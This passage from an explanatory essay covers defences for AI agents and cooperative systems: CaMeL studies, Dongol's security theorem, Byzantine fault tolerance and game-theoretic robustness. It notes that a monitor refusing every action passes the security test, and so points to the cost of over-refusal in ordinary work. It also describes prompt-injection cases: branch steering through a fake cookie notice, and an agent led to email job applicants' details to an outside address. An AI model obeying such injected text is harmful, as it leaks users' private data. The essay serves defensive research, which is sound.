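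In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a record is missing, an ordinary agent can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that.

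The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out steps for whatever the screen might show. These plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that the agent never used. With the defence, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without it. CaMeL also struggles with a request such as "do everything on the list in Bob's email", because the list is untrusted text.

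CaMeL can be added to an agent with little loss of usefulness when the planner can predict the steps, but it makes the agent less useful when the agent needs to change course because of what it reads.

CaMeL also protects the choice of actions better than their content. A stranger's text can still mislead the quarantined model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that if this model drafts a reply, an attacker could use the draft to send instructions to the user's colleagues. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. An agent whose plan included dealing with cookie notices could click it and be taken to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering because the attacker adds no steps and only influences which planned steps the agent follows.

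### When every agent has the same defence

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Schroeder de Witt, also built a team that failed even though every agent used CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for the job applicants' records, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The database contained a malicious instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

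The repair gives each request between agents two fields. One holds instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other holds data, which keeps its record of origin and which the receiving planner can't read. On average across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without any CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with the repair. On the maintenance tasks, the repair lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

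The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than the argument for why the repair works. That argument assumes that CaMeL's interpreter tracks data correctly, and other researchers have found cases it misses. Still, the second field was a small change that blocked a class of attack, as was the name that Lowe added to the login protocol.

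*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets out what the agent's designer and the security team must each guarantee. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn only what the reference agent would also have revealed. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who tricks it into sending the calendar hasn't breached security in this sense, because the reference agent would have sent it too, but one who tricks it into including a password-reset code has.

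Dongol proved a theorem that divides security into separate duties for the agent and the monitor, and checked it by computer. In the main case, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The agent's designer may then write any plan. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model doesn't use secrets to decide when to obey.

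But an assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to that message. Dongol notes that the security test doesn't detect this, because the reference agent loses the same tool, and that a monitor that refuses every action would pass the test. As with over-refusal, someone also has to count how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes.

### Agreement among honest and hostile members

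TLS and CaMeL add protection around a cooperative system. Other designs include honest and hostile members in the same model from the start. The oldest of these is Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a group of computers agree even if some of them are faulty or controlled by an attacker.

Suppose a coordinator sends computers A and B an instruction to keep or delete a file, and they then compare what they received. A received "keep", but B reports receiving "delete". Either the coordinator sent them different instructions or B's report is false, and A can't determine which. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that three computers can't reliably agree in this situation if one of them may be hostile.

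A fourth computer, C, solves the problem. If B is the liar, A has heard "keep" from both the coordinator and C, and can outvote B. If the coordinator is the liar, A, B and C honestly exchange what they heard and all reach the same majority. In general, the hostile members must make up less than a third of the group. Signed messages remove this limit if they always arrive on time, because B can't forge the coordinator's signature on an order to delete the file. If messages can be delayed unpredictably, the limit applies even with signatures.

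The voting works the same way whatever the group is deciding, so application programmers can use it without understanding it, much as they use TLS. But honest members must give matching answers, as computers running the same calculation do, and language models often don't. Linked failures can also easily exceed the limit of one third. Ten copies of one model may all obey the same prompt injection, which would give the attacker control of the whole group.

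Standard Byzantine fault tolerance also assumes that everyone who isn't hostile or broken follows the rules, even those who would gain by breaking them. In 2005 Aiyer and colleagues introduced the BAR model, named after its three types of member: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic members always follow the rules, while rational members do so only if it benefits them.

"BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services" describes a backup service, built using the BAR model, whose members store each other's files. A selfish member would like to have its own files stored while deleting everyone else's, so the service makes members sign receipts for the files they accept. If a member later can't produce a file, others can use the receipt as proof of cheating and punish it. A group of members that votes by a Byzantine fault-tolerant method acts as a witness, so nobody can deny having received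 a request. BitTorrent had no comparable record of cheating that carried over from one partner to the next.

The service could withstand any number of selfish members, as long as somewhat less than a third of all members were hostile. Selfish members who conspired counted as hostile. The service was slow even for its time, taking up to four hours to back up 100 megabytes. Aiyer and colleagues had to consider selfishness and malice together when they designed the voting and the punishments. Programmers could then build other services on top of that design without repeating the work.

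### Equilibria that withstand coalitions and malice

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by departing. It says nothing about players who depart together or who don't care what they gain. In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a stricter standard. A set of strategies is (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions whatever any t players do:

- None of the other players ends up worse off than if everyone had followed the strategies.
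- No coalition of up to k of the other players can depart in a way that makes any of its members better off.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium only has to meet the second condition, with k = 1 and t = 0.

The four-player stag hunt shows how demanding this standard is. If everyone hunts stag, each player scores 10, and no coalition of any size can do better. But one hostile player can reduce the others to zero, so hunting stag isn't robust for t = 1. If everyone hunts hare, each scores 3 whatever the others do. Players could gain by switching only if all four hunted stag, so hunting hare is robust when k + t ≤ 3. A designer who requires robustness to even one hostile player therefore has to give up the better outcome. Others may prefer to accept some risk, since the standard doesn't consider how likely a hostile player is.

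### When fear of malice helps

In 2006, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer asked how much damage malicious players do to a group of already selfish players. The survey *SoK* (2019) explains that their measure, the price of malice, compares the worst stable outcome when malicious players are present with the worst when they are absent. They applied it to a game about computer viruses. In the game, as *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (2019) describes it, each computer owner in a network decides whether to buy protection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach without passing through a protected one.

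*On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (2011) sets the cost of protection at C and an unprotected owner's expected loss at L · k/n, where L is the damage from an infection, n is the number of computers and k is the size of the connected unprotected group that includes the owner's computer. Suppose seven computers stand in a row, protection costs $35 and an infection does $70 of damage. An unprotected owner expects to lose $10 for each computer in the group.

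If only the middle computer has protection, the other six form two groups of three. Each owner in those groups expects to lose $30, so none of them will spend $35 on protection. The middle owner would expect to lose $70 without protection, so keeps it. This arrangement is stable and costs $215 in total. Protecting the second, fourth and sixth computers instead would cost only $145 in total, but the second owner could save $5 by dropping protection and joining a group of three.

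Now suppose the middle owner is malicious and only pretends to have protection. If nobody suspects this, the virus reaches every computer and the six honest owners lose $420 between them. The price of malice is 420/215, or about 2.

The result changes if the owners know that one of them may be lying and prepare for the worst. In the first arrangement, an unprotected owner now fears a loss of $70 and buys protection. The $145 arrangement becomes stable, because an unprotected owner there fears being in a group of at most three, while the second owner would risk being in a group of five by dropping protection. Even if one of the three protected owners is lying, the six honest ones lose $150 in total, or $25 each, compared with about $31 per owner when everyone was honest and nobody was afraid.

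Moscibroda and colleagues called this the fear factor. It works here because protection also benefits the neighbours, so selfish owners buy too little of it. Fear makes them buy more. In the stag hunt, caution hurts the other players, as it did when El Mir and colleagues warned the models about hidden messages. A designer therefore needs to know whether caution helps or harms the others before warning participants about malice.

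### Conditions for dividing the work

Dividing the work is safest when the people building a defence state exactly what it guarantees. The shop's programmers know that TLS protects the connection but doesn't guarantee that the other party is honest, so they know to handle fraud themselves. The auction's designers also had a clear guarantee, but it didn't cover copying. A guarantee is much more useful if it holds regardless of what else is running.

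The channel between the parts must also be small enough to check. TLS, for example, accepts a server's name and some data. The CaMeL team failed when one text field carried both instructions and data, and the repair was to separate them. An instruction such as "trust your teammates" has no such limits, because it can affect anything the model says or does.

Finally, the attack must not exploit the cooperative strategy itself. An eavesdropper can read a shop's unencrypted orders whatever the shop sells, so encryption can stop him without changing how the shop does business. But when a player exploits a strategy's forgiveness, the only way to remove that weakness is to change the strategy. This is why EIR-MAPPO's agents had to learn to cooperate and to watch for traitors at the same time, and why programs that read each other's code do so as part of deciding whether to cooperate.
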